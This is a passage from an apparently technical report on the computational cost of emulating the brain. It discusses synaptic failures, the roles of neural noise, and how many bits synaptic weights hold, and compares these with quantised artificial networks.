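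Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, argued that synaptic failures can save energy without reducing the information a neuron sends on. In a simplified calculation, a neuron either fires or doesn't in each short interval, so its axon can send only a yes or a no. If it fires in 5% of intervals, this signal carries about 0.29 bits on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Suppose many independent spikes reach the cell in the same interval and each fails to get through with probability f. The total that gets through still contains about −½ log₂(f) bits about the total that arrived. That is half a bit at f = 0.5 and 0.29 bits at f = 0.67. So up to a failure rate of about two-thirds, the synapses deliver at least as much information as the axon can carry, and making them more reliable would only add information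 that could not leave the cell. For a neuron that fires in only 1% of intervals, the same calculation gives a limit close to 90%.

The calculation gives an upper limit, and real neurons will do worse. A cell that compares its total input with a threshold loses some information at any failure rate. The argument also assumes that a cell has many inputs of similar strength, that they arrive independently, and that only their total matters. In a neuron that depends on a few strong synapses, every failure would have a noticeable effect. *Information transmission efficiency in neuronal communication systems* (Paprocki, Szczepanski and Kolbuk, 2013) found in simulations of Levy and Baxter's model neuron that synaptic noise made transmission up to twice as efficient, but mainly when the firing threshold was low.

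*Enhancement of information transmission efficiency by synaptic failures* (2004) shows that information per vesicle released can rise as failures become more common. That can't hold for every pattern of spikes. If a spike arrives in one interval out of 20, independently of all the others, a perfect synapse transmits 5.7 bits per release, and one that transmits only a quarter of spikes manages about 4.5. Failures can help when spikes carry much of the same information, as in a burst, because losing one spike then loses little information. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, conclude that noise increases the total information only in restricted conditions, and information per release in broader ones. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* adds that earlier studies of failure left out short-term plasticity,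 which changes how synapses respond to these natural patterns.

There is good evidence that a synapse can trade information for energy. *Energy-Efficient Information Transfer by Visual Pathway Synapses* studied the synapse that relays signals from the retina towards the cortex. Making its currents larger than normal let more information through, so the synapse does not transmit as much as it could. But currents either larger or smaller than normal transmitted less information per unit of energy. Because this synapse is unusually strong and might be a special case, *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* later studied the next one in the pathway. The work on the relay synapse varied the size of the response, not the release probability, so it doesn't show that synapses fail to transmit in order to save energy.

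*Effects of Metabolic Energy on Synaptic Transmission and Dendritic Integration* reports a contrary result from Lu and colleagues, who found that synapses with a high release probability use energy more efficiently. But they counted only the energy used by the sending side, and the receiving side uses far more.

Most of these models cover a single synapse or a pair of neurons, so their results may not hold for a whole circuit. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* (Schug, Benzing and Steger, 2021) trained whole networks with unreliable synapses on a task. Transmission failures still improved energy efficiency, and the networks spent most of their energy on a small number of important synapses. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* trained a network to classify well under a penalty for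 reliability, and some of its synapses also became much noisier than others. These networks are artificial and their energy use is assumed, but the results show that the saving can persist in a whole circuit.

The newest evidence comes from Malkin and colleagues, who tested the energy explanation on five published datasets of recordings from individual synapses, taken from slices of visual cortex and from the hippocampus. The datasets give the mean and variance of each synapse's response before and after a procedure that changed its strength. In their model, a synapse uses energy to maintain a high release probability p, because it has to pump calcium back out, and to keep N vesicles ready. The first energy use grows with the fourth root of the odds of release, p/(1−p), and the second in proportion to N. At a fixed mean response, the variance is inversely proportional to the product of N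 and these odds. With total energy E, N can grow in proportion to E and the odds in proportion to E⁴, so precision, the inverse of the variance, grows as E⁵, and doubling it takes only about 15% more energy.

The synapses clustered near the lowest energy that the model allows for their mean and variance. The model also predicted the variance after the synapses changed strength, which the researchers had held back as a test. But they inferred the energy from the same responses rather than measuring it, and they chose the two costs partly because these fitted the data best. At least some of the recordings came from slices, where release is probably more reliable than in a living brain.

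Their saving is also different from Levy and Baxter's. A synapse that releases a quarter of the time, with responses four times as large, sends the same average current as a reliable one, and the receiving cell spends about the same energy on it. Failure then saves energy only on the sending side. Levy and Baxter's neuron saves energy on the receiving side because it gets less input overall. Either saving could exist without the other. According to Carlsmith's notes of their conversation, Erik De Schutter said that some people hypothesise that failure is about energy efficiency, "but there is no proof of this". The later work makes the hypothesis more plausible without proving it. Another explanation is that synapses use failures to represent uncertainty about their own strength.

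### What failure does to the operation count

Synaptic failures give little reason to lower the standard FLOP estimate. If each synapse has one site and p is 0.25, three-quarters of synaptic events do nothing, but this doesn't justify dividing the estimate by four. To skip the failed events, a computer must first determine which ones failed, and that takes a random draw per event, which requires at least as much computation as the addition it saves. If the failures are only noise, the simplest program makes no draws and adds the average effect, pq, each time a spike arrives. This takes one FLOP per event, which the low end of the standard estimate already assumes.

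The table compares four ways of handling failure, assuming 1e15 synapses at 0.16 spikes per second and p = 0.25. The counts of operations per event are rough.

| What the program does | Operations | Total per second |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the average push at every event | 1 per event | 1.6e14 |
| Makes a random draw at every event and adds the push if the synapse releases | About 5 per event | 8e14 |
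| Draws how many synapses to skip before the next release | About 5 per release | 2e14 |
| Tracks facilitation and depression at every event | About 20 to 40 per event | 3e15 to 6e15 |

The third method takes fewer operations when failures are common, but it needs groups of synapses with the same release probability, p. If each release takes five operations, the method takes fewer operations than adding the average only when p is below 0.2. At p = 0.1 it would take about 8e13 operations per second, half as many as adding the average. That saving is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which is factors of ten.

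Replacing the averages with a smaller number of dependable connections could save more. If the inputs are independent, 10,000 synapses that work a quarter of the time give a total with the same relative fluctuations as 2,500 that always work. A computer could then drop three-quarters of the connections without making the total any noisier. But the 10,000 inputs come from many different neurons, and a cell that ignores most of them may lose information that only they carry. Dropping them is safe only if the inputs are largely interchangeable, which can't be determined from the failure rate.

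Artificial networks can tolerate some transmission failure. *Probabilistic Spike Propagation for Efficient Hardware Implementation of Spiking Neural Networks* describes a method that saves energy by passing on only a random subset of spikes, in networks that were not designed for this. The method relies on the networks averaging their spikes over time, so it might not work for a circuit in which the timing of single spikes matters.

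Adding the average push also removes the fluctuations in a neuron's input. A neuron whose average input stays just below its threshold fires only when fluctuations carry it over, so removing them would change how often it fires. Drawing one random number for the neuron's whole input can restore the fluctuations without a draw at every synapse.

That shortcut works if the randomness is simple, which De Schutter doubted. He told Carlsmith that neural network models almost never include it, so their success doesn't settle whether the brain needs it. One possible complication is that the probability of release depends on many things, including recent spikes, the type of receiving neuron and the local concentration of other transmitters. Most of these change slowly or not at all, so a model could store them as part of the weight. Recent spikes do need tracking at each event, but even at 40 FLOPs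 this fits within the 100 that Carlsmith's high estimate allows. Tracking them also requires storing two more numbers for each synapse, one for the ready vesicles and one for the current release probability, which triples the memory if the weight is a single number.

The other complication would be more serious. If neighbouring synapses tended to succeed or fail together on the same spike, drawing each synapse's outcome separately would give the wrong totals, and a model would have to track how the synapses influence one another. Branco and Staras's finding that neighbours have similar release probabilities doesn't show that they succeed or fail together, since synapses with the same probability can still release independently.

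## What noise can contribute to computation

A neuron in an animal's visual cortex fires a different number of spikes almost every time the animal sees the same picture. Random failure at synapses is only one possible cause of this trial-to-trial variability. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* compares cortical activity to a Poisson process, in which spikes arrive at random at a fixed average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a neuron that averages 9 spikes per trial usually fires between 6 and 12. If some of this variation is useful, a computer that left it out would perform worse than the brain, and one that reproduced it would need extra operations.

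### How much of the variability is noise

The machinery that produces spikes adds little variation of its own. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, injected current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex, after blocking the synaptic receptors so that the electrode was the only real input. When they repeated a steady current lasting 0.9 seconds, the number of spikes hardly changed, but their timing drifted. The first spike varied by about 0.6 milliseconds and the last by about 31. They then added rapid fluctuations, like those that many synapses would produce together, and injected the same fluctuating current repeatedly. In the best recordings, nearly every spike now fell into a cluster less than a millisecond wide. A sudden rise in current carries the cell across its threshold quickly, which leaves little time for small internal disturbances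 to shift the spike.

In a living brain, a neuron's input changes from one repeat of a stimulus to the next. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues studied the barrel cortex of rats, which processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. Each of those can disturb further cells, so the network's activity soon departs from what it would have been. Inhibitory neurons presumably stop the number of spikes from growing uncontrollably, but they don't restore the original pattern. The researchers calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's membrane potential vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of the stimulus. A code that depended on exact spike times would need very large, fast inputs to work despite this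 noise, and they rarely saw any. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mostly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some period carries the information.

Spike timing may still be reliable for short periods despite noise. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, built a detailed computer model of a piece of rat cortex. Random transmitter release was a critical source of variability in the model, and its activity diverged rapidly. But weak input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, could briefly overcome the chaos and produce reliable spike times. Amplification can also help a signal, since rodents can detect a rapid burst of spikes that an experimenter triggers in a single neuron of their barrel cortex.

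Some apparent noise is a signal that the experimenter didn't measure. Suppose a neuron fires an average of 2 spikes per trial when a mouse sits still and 8 when it runs, with Poisson variation in both cases. If the mouse runs in half the trials and the experimenter doesn't record which ones, the neuron has a mean of 5 spikes and a variance of 14, nearly three times the Poisson value. Running accounts for 9 of the 14. Whether that part is noise depends on how the neuron's signal is used. A circuit that corrects vision for movement can use it, but it interferes with a circuit that only identifies images, unless that circuit can subtract the effect of running.

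Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, show how much difference tracking behaviour can make to measurements of neural noise. They recorded from barrel cortex while mice controlled their own touches with learned whisker movements. More than 70% of the spikes came in windows of a few milliseconds after a whisker made contact. The responses varied less than a Poisson process would, and often as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron that averages 0.4 spikes per touch can't fire 0.4 of a spike, so its variance is at least 0.24, which it reaches by firing once on 40% of touches and not at all on the rest. A Poisson process with the same mean has a variance of 0.4. The recordings come from one layer of one sensory area, close to the input, so there could still be a lot of real noise elsewhere.

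### Noise and thresholds

Noise is a resource only if removing it makes performance worse even after the rest of the system has re-tuned. Re-tuning matters because a system that developed with noise will often fail if the noise is removed and nothing else changes. Energy savings are a separate benefit. If a noisy synapse performs worse than a reliable one but uses less energy, the brain tolerates the noise to save energy, and a computer doesn't need to copy it.

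Stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a system detect a weak signal, is a good example of why re-tuning matters. Suppose a neuron fires when its membrane potential is 10 millivolts above rest. Its input brings it to 7 millivolts when a signal is absent and to 9 when it is present. Without noise it never fires, so its output reveals nothing. Adding random fluctuations with a bell-shaped distribution gives these chances of firing:

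| Typical size of the noise (standard deviation) | Signal absent | Signal present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mV | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 1 mV | 0.1% | 16% | 16 points |
| 2 mV | 7% | 31% | 24 points |
| 5 mV | 27% | 42% | 15 points |
| 10 mV | 38% | 46% | 8 points |

In this example, the neuron detects the signal best with a moderate amount of noise. But with the threshold lowered to 8 millivolts and no noise, it fires every time the signal is present and never when it is absent, so the noise was only compensating for a threshold set too high.

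Noise can help a group of neurons represent a graded signal. If 100 neurons share one threshold and have no noise, they all fire or all stay silent. With independent noise, the fraction that fires rises smoothly with the signal. Giving the neurons different thresholds has the same effect without noise, so this benefit of noise, called stochastic resonance, helps only when thresholds can't adapt, perhaps because the signal's strength is unpredictable.

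Experimenters in the 1990s found that added noise improved the response of crayfish sensory hairs to weak water movements, and that paddlefish caught plankton from further away when the water carried a moderate amount of electrical noise. In both cases the noise came from outside the animal, so the results don't show that brains generate noise to improve sensing.

### Sampling from possibilities

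The strongest theoretical case for noise comes from problems where the evidence fits several explanations, so a good answer gives each one a probability. Thirty unknown yes-or-no facts have about a billion possible combinations, which is a lot to check one by one. A sampling method instead moves at random from one combination to another, visiting each in proportion to its probability. The fraction of time a fact spends at "yes" estimates the probability that it is true.

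In *Neural Dynamics as Sampling*, Buesing, Bill and colleagues (2011) proved that a network of randomly spiking neurons can sample from a probability distribution. Each neuron represents one fact, which counts as "yes" for a short fixed time after the neuron fires. The neuron's membrane potential must equal the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no"), given the current state of all the other neurons. A potential of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of "yes", and a potential of 2 to about 88%. Fixing some neurons at observed values makes the rest sample from the explanations that fit those observations. Earlier methods needed random steps that don't resemble real spiking, whereas this one allows for the recovery period after a spike and for effects on other cells that last some time. They used it to simulate how perception of an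 ambiguous image can switch between two interpretations.

The simplest version of the sampling method requires two connected neurons to affect each other equally strongly, which is a poor description of the brain. Pecevski, Buesing and Maass (2011), in *Probabilistic Inference in General Graphical Models through Sampling in Stochastic Networks*, extended the method to a much wider range of problems by adding small circuits and dendrites that combine inputs nonlinearly. These problems include "explaining away", where learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain a less likely reason for wet grass. Pecevski and colleagues call trial-to-trial variability a necessary ingredient of this kind of computation.

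Buesing and colleagues' method needs noise, because without randomness the network would stop visiting the possibilities in the right proportions. But deterministic methods can also estimate probabilities. In one class of them, units pass partial results to each other. Buesing and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are theoretically sound, but think they are harder to reconcile with how variable real neurons are.

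A sampling network is slow if it has only one neuron per fact. Estimating a 50% probability to within about 5 percentage points takes 100 independent samples, or two seconds if each lasts 20 milliseconds. *Ensembles of Spiking Neurons with Noise Support Optimal Probabilistic Inference* (Legenstein and Maass, 2014) uses a group of neurons for each fact, so that the network can follow probabilities that change quickly. If their spikes are independent, 100 neurons could provide the 100 samples in 20 milliseconds. Neurons that appear redundant would then each contribute a sample.

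All of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulations. Variability in animals fits both this theory and theories in which noise has no use. In *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a different kind of spiking network solved explaining-away problems accurately with no noise in its input. Adding a little noise shifted its spike times noticeably but left its errors almost unchanged. With 30 times as much noise, the pattern of spikes looked completely different, but the errors rose only modestly. Irregular spiking in an animal that is weighing explanations is therefore weak evidence that the irregularity helps with the computation.

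### Exploration during learning

An animal that always did the same thing in the same situation would never find out whether something else worked better. Random variation supplies the alternatives. In a simple version, the brain adds small random changes to the activity of its neurons or the strength of its connections, and then compares the reward with the usual one. The learning rule is

change in weight = learning rate × (reward − usual reward) × random change

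The connection shifts in the direction of the random change if the result was better than usual, and in the opposite direction if it was worse. If the random term is zero, nothing is learned.

Songbirds provide some of the best evidence in animals that variability can help learning. Young zebra finches sing variable songs while they learn to copy an adult. Silencing a forebrain area called LMAN makes the songs much more regular, and young birds with damage to it don't develop a normal song. LMAN also seems to send signals that guide the song toward the adult's, so damaging it removes more than noise. Still, a dedicated brain area produces the variation during learning, which is hard to explain if the variation is just a by-product of unreliable cells.

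*Synaptic Sampling* applies the idea to the connections between neurons. Random changes keep the weights moving among many settings that fit what the network has learned, so they never settle on a single best one. In simulations, this let the networks keep adapting to unforeseen changes. There is much less evidence that real synapses use random changes this way than there is for songbirds.

A computer may need less random exploration than a brain. Artificial networks usually learn by calculating, in one backward pass, how a small change in each weight would affect the error, so they don't need random trials to learn which way to move each one. They still have to try actions whose results they can't calculate, but that takes a few random choices per action, far fewer than one per synaptic event.

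### Random masking and important synapses

Engineers also add noise to artificial networks on purpose. The best-known method, dropout, sets a random selection of units, often half of them, to zero for each training example and scales up the rest. This stops the network from depending on a particular combination of units, so it is less likely to memorise accidental details of its training data. After training, the network uses every unit.

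Dropout is most useful when data are scarce, and developers of large language models often train without it because they have so much text. Forethought roughly estimates that a brain takes in far fewer data points than it has synapses, so it might benefit from something similar. But synaptic failure is only loosely similar to dropout. Dropout silences a unit's output to every unit that receives it, while synapses can fail one at a time. Developers also turn dropout off after training, but the brain can't turn off synaptic failure, so it loses accuracy when it uses what it has learned.

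The networks that Schug and colleagues trained with unreliable synapses are closer to the brain, because each connection has its own random mask. When every synapse had the same fixed release probability, the version most like dropout, the network needed more energy than one without noise. Noise saved energy only when learning could change the probabilities. A synapse's release probability rose when the gradient on its weight was large and otherwise fell, to a minimum of 0.25. Removing the synapses with low probabilities then harmed performance much less than removing synapses at random, so the release probability had come to reflect how much each synapse mattered.

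The researchers used this record to protect old memories. They multiplied each synapse's learning rate by one minus its release probability, so a synapse with a release probability of 0.9 learned at a tenth of the full speed. They also froze a synapse's release probability once it was high enough. The network then learned five tasks in a row, such as telling odd digits from even ones with a new pair of digits each time, and forgot less than an ordinary network. To test whether the learned release probabilities mattered, they fixed actual release at 0.5 but kept the slower learning for important synapses. After they re-tuned the settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on the digit tasks and by 5.6 points on a version with scrambled images.

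That result doesn't show that noise protects memories, because the synapses in both versions were random. The researchers think the gain came from sparsity, since tasks that use fewer strong connections interfere less with one another. A computer could get the same protection by storing a separate importance value for each weight. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which does this without random synapses, did worse than their network on the main test and similarly or worse on others, but it isn't clear that the noise accounts for the difference. Their only evidence from animals is that, in recordings from rat visual cortex, synapses with a higher release probability changed less when a procedure altered their strength.

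### Synapses that may signal uncertainty

A synapse's variability could also indicate how reliable its weight is. Aitchison, Pouget and Latham (2014), in *Probabilistic Synapses*, propose that a synapse keeps both a best estimate of its ideal weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. It updates them by Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Each synapse's learning rate is its uncertainty (expressed as a variance) divided by the variability of the error signal, so an uncertain synapse changes more in response to new information than a well-established one. Each incoming spike reduces the uncertainty, which slowly grows again because the ideal weight drifts as the world changes. In simulations, this rule made smaller errors than the standard rule with a single learning rate, even when that rate was the best possible.

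Noise plays a role only in their second hypothesis, that a synapse's response varies in size by exactly as much as its weight is uncertain. The rest of the brain could then account for the uncertainty in its decisions. The two hypotheses are independent. A computer could store the uncertainty as a second number and get all the benefits for learning without any random responses. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (2025) describes an artificial network with a very similar rule, in which each weight's variance sets its learning rate.

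If both hypotheses are right, synapses that receive more spikes should vary less, because they have had more chances to learn. The predicted variability, measured as variance divided by mean, is inversely proportional to the square root of the firing rate, so a synapse that receives 100 times as many spikes should be a tenth as variable. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* reproduces data from the visual cortex of living animals that show a slightly steeper fall, about 17-fold for the same difference in rate. The theory also predicts that more variable synapses learn faster, and recordings from slices of visual cortex agree.

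But the same two patterns appeared in a network that did not need uncertainty. *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses* considers four ways reliability might use energy: pumping out calcium, making vesicle membrane, maintaining the filaments that hold vesicles in place, and moving vesicles around. Halving a synapse's typical fluctuation raises the energy used by a factor of about 1.4 for pumping out calcium and 4 for moving vesicles. When reliability was penalized, the network kept only its important synapses precise. Synapses with busy inputs are usually more important, so they ended up less variable, and a standard training method made them learn more slowly.

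In that network, accuracy fell as noise rose, so noise fails the test. The network tolerated noise only because precision used energy. The researchers offer two incompatible interpretations. Evolution may have arrived at a form of Bayesian inference by saving energy, or synapses may only look Bayesian because they are efficient. Deciding between them would take evidence on whether other parts of the brain use the uncertainty.

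Newer work on energy also leaves open whether noise is useful. Stone (2026), in *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance*, starts from the finding that synapses have as little noise as their energy supply allows. His model accounts for about 77% of the variation in measured energy efficiency as the strength of a synapse's current changes 120-fold. Although this seems to suggest that noise is unwanted, a synapse that benefited from variability would end up at the same limit, because it too would use the least energy that gave the right amount of variability.

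### What useful noise would cost a computer

Even if the brain uses noise in all these ways, they add little to the computation needed to reproduce its function, as long as random numbers take few operations to generate. A simple generator takes about six integer operations per number. If each of 1e11 neurons needs a random number every millisecond, and generating it and comparing it with the neuron's firing probability takes about 10 operations, the total is 1e15 operations per second. That is about as much as simulating simple integrate-and-fire neurons takes anyway, and well below the 1e17 FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range.

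Most of those draws are unnecessary. The program can draw one random number after each spike, add up the neuron's chance of firing at each time step, and make the neuron fire when the sum reaches that number. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, this reduces the number of draws from 1e14 to 1.6e10 per second, though the program still has to calculate the chance of firing at every step.

Generating useful noise takes a lot of computation if the noise has a complicated structure. Independent noise for 10,000 synapses takes 10,000 random draws. If each pair of synapses has its own correlation, the usual method also multiplies those draws by a matrix with 1e8 entries, about half of which are zeros that can be skipped. If the synapses are correlated only through one shared fluctuation, the extra work is one draw in total and one multiplication per synapse.

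A model of the brain would also need more computation if the brain used random events smaller than a spike or a vesicle release, such as single channels opening in the membrane. These events are far more numerous than synaptic events, and the model might have to sample each one. Mainen and Sejnowski's results make it unlikely that the brain uses the random opening of the channels that generate spikes, since spike timing was so reliable when the same input was repeated.

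The type of computer also matters. In a conventional network that uses 1e15 weights ten times per second, drawing a new random value each time a weight is used would add about 5e16 operations per second to the minimum of 1e16. Adding one random value to each neuron's total input avoids nearly all of these extra operations. But if a neuron has a few strong inputs, this gives the wrong distribution, and the program has to draw random values for those inputs separately.

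## How precise synaptic weights are

Random release makes a synapse's response vary from spike to spike, but its average response can still be quite precise. That precision determines how many bits a computer needs for each weight. Ordinary FLOPs use numbers of 16 to 64 bits. If a synaptic weight has only four or five bits of precision, the brain's weights fit in less memory and each operation on them needs simpler circuitry, but the number of operations stays the same.

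### Pairs of synapses with the same history

Measuring a synapse's weight from electrical responses takes hundreds of spikes, because random transmitter release makes the responses vary. Weight can also be estimated from anatomy. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex and hippocampus sit on spines, tiny bulbs joined to a dendrite by thin necks, and synapses on spines with larger heads tend to be stronger. An axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both have received the same spikes, and the receiving cell's activity has been much the same at both, so any rule that sets strength from this history should make them the same size. The remaining difference in size puts an upper limit on how imprecise the process that sets strength can be.

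Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct every synapse in a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, which contained 287 complete spines. They compared spine head volumes in pairs where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite, using ten pairs from this block and seven from two other rats. The median coefficient of variation (CV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) within a pair was 0.083, so in a typical pair the larger head had about 18% more volume than the smaller one. Small pairs matched as closely as large ones. When one axon made synapses on two different dendrites, the CV was 0.39 and the head volumes matched no better than those of random pairs.

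Some of the difference within pairs comes from errors in tracing the images and from histories that were not quite identical, so the true imprecision may be smaller than 0.083. It could also be larger, because the paired synapses lay within a few micrometres of each other, and a shared local supply of molecules could have made them more alike than their history alone would.

### From spread to distinguishable sizes

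Suppose plasticity aims for a particular size and lands near it, with a bell-shaped spread of 8.3%. Two target sizes count as different if an observer who sees only the result can usually tell which one was the target. Bartol and colleagues spaced the targets so that neighbouring bell curves overlap by 31%, which lets an ideal observer choose correctly 69% of the time. Researchers who study perception often use this threshold. The spacing is

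step = 2 × CV × z × size

where z ≈ 1.015 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that takes in 69% of a bell curve. With a CV of 0.083, each target is 17% larger than the one below it. The largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest, so the range has room for log(60)/log(1.17) ≈ 26 sizes, and specifying one of 26 takes log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

The choice of threshold changes the number of bits only modestly, because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of sizes. If the intervals cover 95% of each curve, the formula gives 15 sizes, or 3.9 bits. How the standard deviation is calculated has a similar effect. With only two measurements, the usual correction for small samples makes the standard deviation 1.41 times as large, which raises the CV to about 0.12. The same formula then gives 19 sizes, or 4.2 bits.

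Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, made this correction and replaced the bell curves with bins. They sorted 288 spine heads from the same block of rat tissue by volume. The first bin held the smallest head and every head whose CV with it was below 0.12, the next bin started with the smallest head left over, and so on, giving 24 bins. If every bin were equally full, a synapse's size would carry 4.59 bits, but some sizes are more common than others, so it carries 4.1.

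The new method is less sensitive to rare, very large spines. Adding one such spine from an earlier dataset raises the older count from 26 to 39, but the newer one only from 24 to 25. But the two results agree partly because they come from the same tissue. The newer CV is based on ten pairs, and the standard error on the 24 bins is 5.4.

A synapse that releases transmitter at random can settle on such a precise size only if it averages over many spikes. If random release were the only source of variation, the number of spikes it needs would be

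n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

where p is the release probability. For a CV of 0.083, that comes to about 145 spikes at p = 0.5 and about 1,300 at p = 0.1. At one spike per second this takes between 2.4 and 22 minutes. At Lennie's average for the human cortex, 0.16 spikes per second, it would take between 15 minutes and more than two hours. The same arithmetic limits how well another cell can read the weight. One spike reveals very little of the 4.7 bits, so the receiving neuron benefits from the full precision only by combining many spikes or many synapses.

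### Two groups of sizes in the cortex

The evidence for finely graded sizes is weaker in the cortex. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 pyramidal cells, a common type of excitatory neuron, in the visual cortex of one mouse (*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, 2022). On a logarithmic scale, two overlapping bell curves fitted the spine volumes much better than one. About 77% of the synapses belonged to a group centred on 0.04 cubic micrometres and 23% to a group centred on 0.17.

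In 160 cases, one cell made exactly two synapses on another. According to the fit, both synapses belonged to the same group in 82% of these pairs, compared with 51% expected by chance. But within a group, the two sizes were unrelated. The larger of two synapses in the same group was typically 60% to 70% bigger than the smaller, compared with 18% in the rats.

If shared history decides only which group a synapse joins, the synapse stores at most one bit of that history. Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that most of the remaining variation comes from spontaneous changes in spine size, which continue even when experimenters block neural activity. Another possible source is activity confined to one stretch of dendrite. This might explain why the two sets of results differ, because the synapses in each rat pair were a few micrometres apart, while those in half of the mouse pairs were more than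 46 micrometres apart and could be on different branches.

The two groups may not be a general feature of the cortex either. The test for two separate peaks on these paired synapses was only just significant (p = 0.04). The peaks disappeared when the analysis included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the block, probably because these came from many types of cell. Dorkenwald and colleagues also note that paired synapses in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, don't match in size at all. The 4.7-bit estimate therefore describes one small region of the rat brain. For the brain as a whole, the evidence is consistent with anything from one to five bits.

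### What the weights could store

At 4.7 bits each, 1e14 synapses could hold 4.7e14 bits, or about 59 terabytes, and 1e15 synapses could hold about 590. At one bit each, the totals are 12.5 and 125 terabytes.

A computer would need more memory than this because it also has to store which neurons each synapse connects. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 36 bits, nearly eight times as many as the weight. Storing both for 1e15 synapses takes about 5,100 terabytes, though a good program could need much less, since most connections are local. Carlsmith notes that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the memory for its 10,000 terabytes of weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. The choice of which neurons to connect can also store memories. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* includes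 this choice in its estimate of memory capacity, because growing a new synapse on one of several possible targets stores information just as changing a weight does.

These totals are capacities, and the knowledge in a brain may take up far less. To fill 59 terabytes in thirty years, a person would have to store about half a million new bits every second. Counting states also assumes an observer who can inspect every synapse, but a brain has to retrieve what it stored through the spikes of its neurons. The spread in synapse sizes could also come from something other than learning, as much of it seems to in the mouse.

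One also cannot simply add up the bits in separate synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* calculates how much information the connections of a simple memory network carry about the patterns it has stored. It finds synergy, meaning that a group of connections can carry more information together than the sum of what each carries alone.

### Artificial networks with few bits

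Engineers also ask how precise the weights in an artificial network need to be. They can round each weight to one of a few allowed values, which is called quantisation. With 4 bits there are 16 values, so a weight of 0.234 might become 0.2. A small block of weights usually shares a scale factor, which stretches the allowed values to fit the block.

| Bits per weight | Possible values | Memory for 1e14 weights |
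|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 200 terabytes |
| 8 | 256 | 100 terabytes |
| 4.7 (rat hippocampus) | 26 | 59 terabytes |
| 4 | 16 | 50 terabytes |
| 1.58 (three values) | 3 | 20 terabytes |
| 1 (two groups of sizes) | 2 | 12.5 terabytes |

A trained language model usually loses almost no accuracy when engineers round its weights to 8 bits, and little at 4 bits if they choose the scale factors carefully. Developers now release models in this form. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights at about 4.25 bits each, which is within the range measured for synapses in the rat hippocampus.

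Training at low precision is harder, because learning consists of many tiny changes. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and a weight of 0.2 should grow by 0.001 at each step. If the program rounds after every step, the weight returns to 0.2 each time, when it should have reached 1.2 after 1,000 steps. The usual solution is to keep a second copy of each weight at high precision, add the small changes to that copy, and round it only for the multiplications. A common training method also stores two running averages for every weight. At 32 bits each, the three numbers take 96 bits per weight during training, even if the finished network uses only 4.

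The multiplications themselves can use few bits during training too. Scaling laws from 2024 suggested that 7 or 8 bits would be the most efficient precision, and that rounding a finished model's weights does more damage the more text the model was trained on. In 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a language model with 12 billion weights using 4-bit arithmetic for most of its multiplications and reported nearly the same accuracy as with 8 bits, so better number formats may have lowered the most efficient precision.

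Below 2 bits, rounding a finished model usually ruins it, so the network has to learn with coarse weights from the start. BitNet, a series of models from Microsoft, restricts each weight to −1, 0 or +1. According to its developers, a version with 2 billion weights, released in 2025, scored about as well on standard tests as ordinary models of similar size. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss due to rounding, because the models also differed in their training data. BitNet also uses 8 bits for the signals between units and, like other networks trained with coarse weights, keeps a high-precision copy of its weights during training.

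If a brain-like network tolerates coarse weights as well as these models do, it could run on the four or five bits estimated from the anatomy, and perhaps on fewer. Each BitNet weight has three possible values, so three weights have 27 combinations, about as many as the 26 synapse sizes in the rat. Extra connections can therefore make up for coarse weights. The circuitry for multiplying two whole numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 4-bit multiplier needs about a quarter as much as an 8-bit one. The standard estimate in FLOP/s stays the same, but a chip built for short numbers could deliver it with less hardware and energy than ordinary floating-point arithmetic would need.

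### Why learning may need hidden variables

A brain never stops learning, so it can't discard the high-precision copy of its weights the way an engineer can after training a network. If a synapse stored only its strength, new memories would overwrite old ones. Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) argue in *A memory frontier for complex synapses* for treating a synapse as a system with many internal states instead of a single number.

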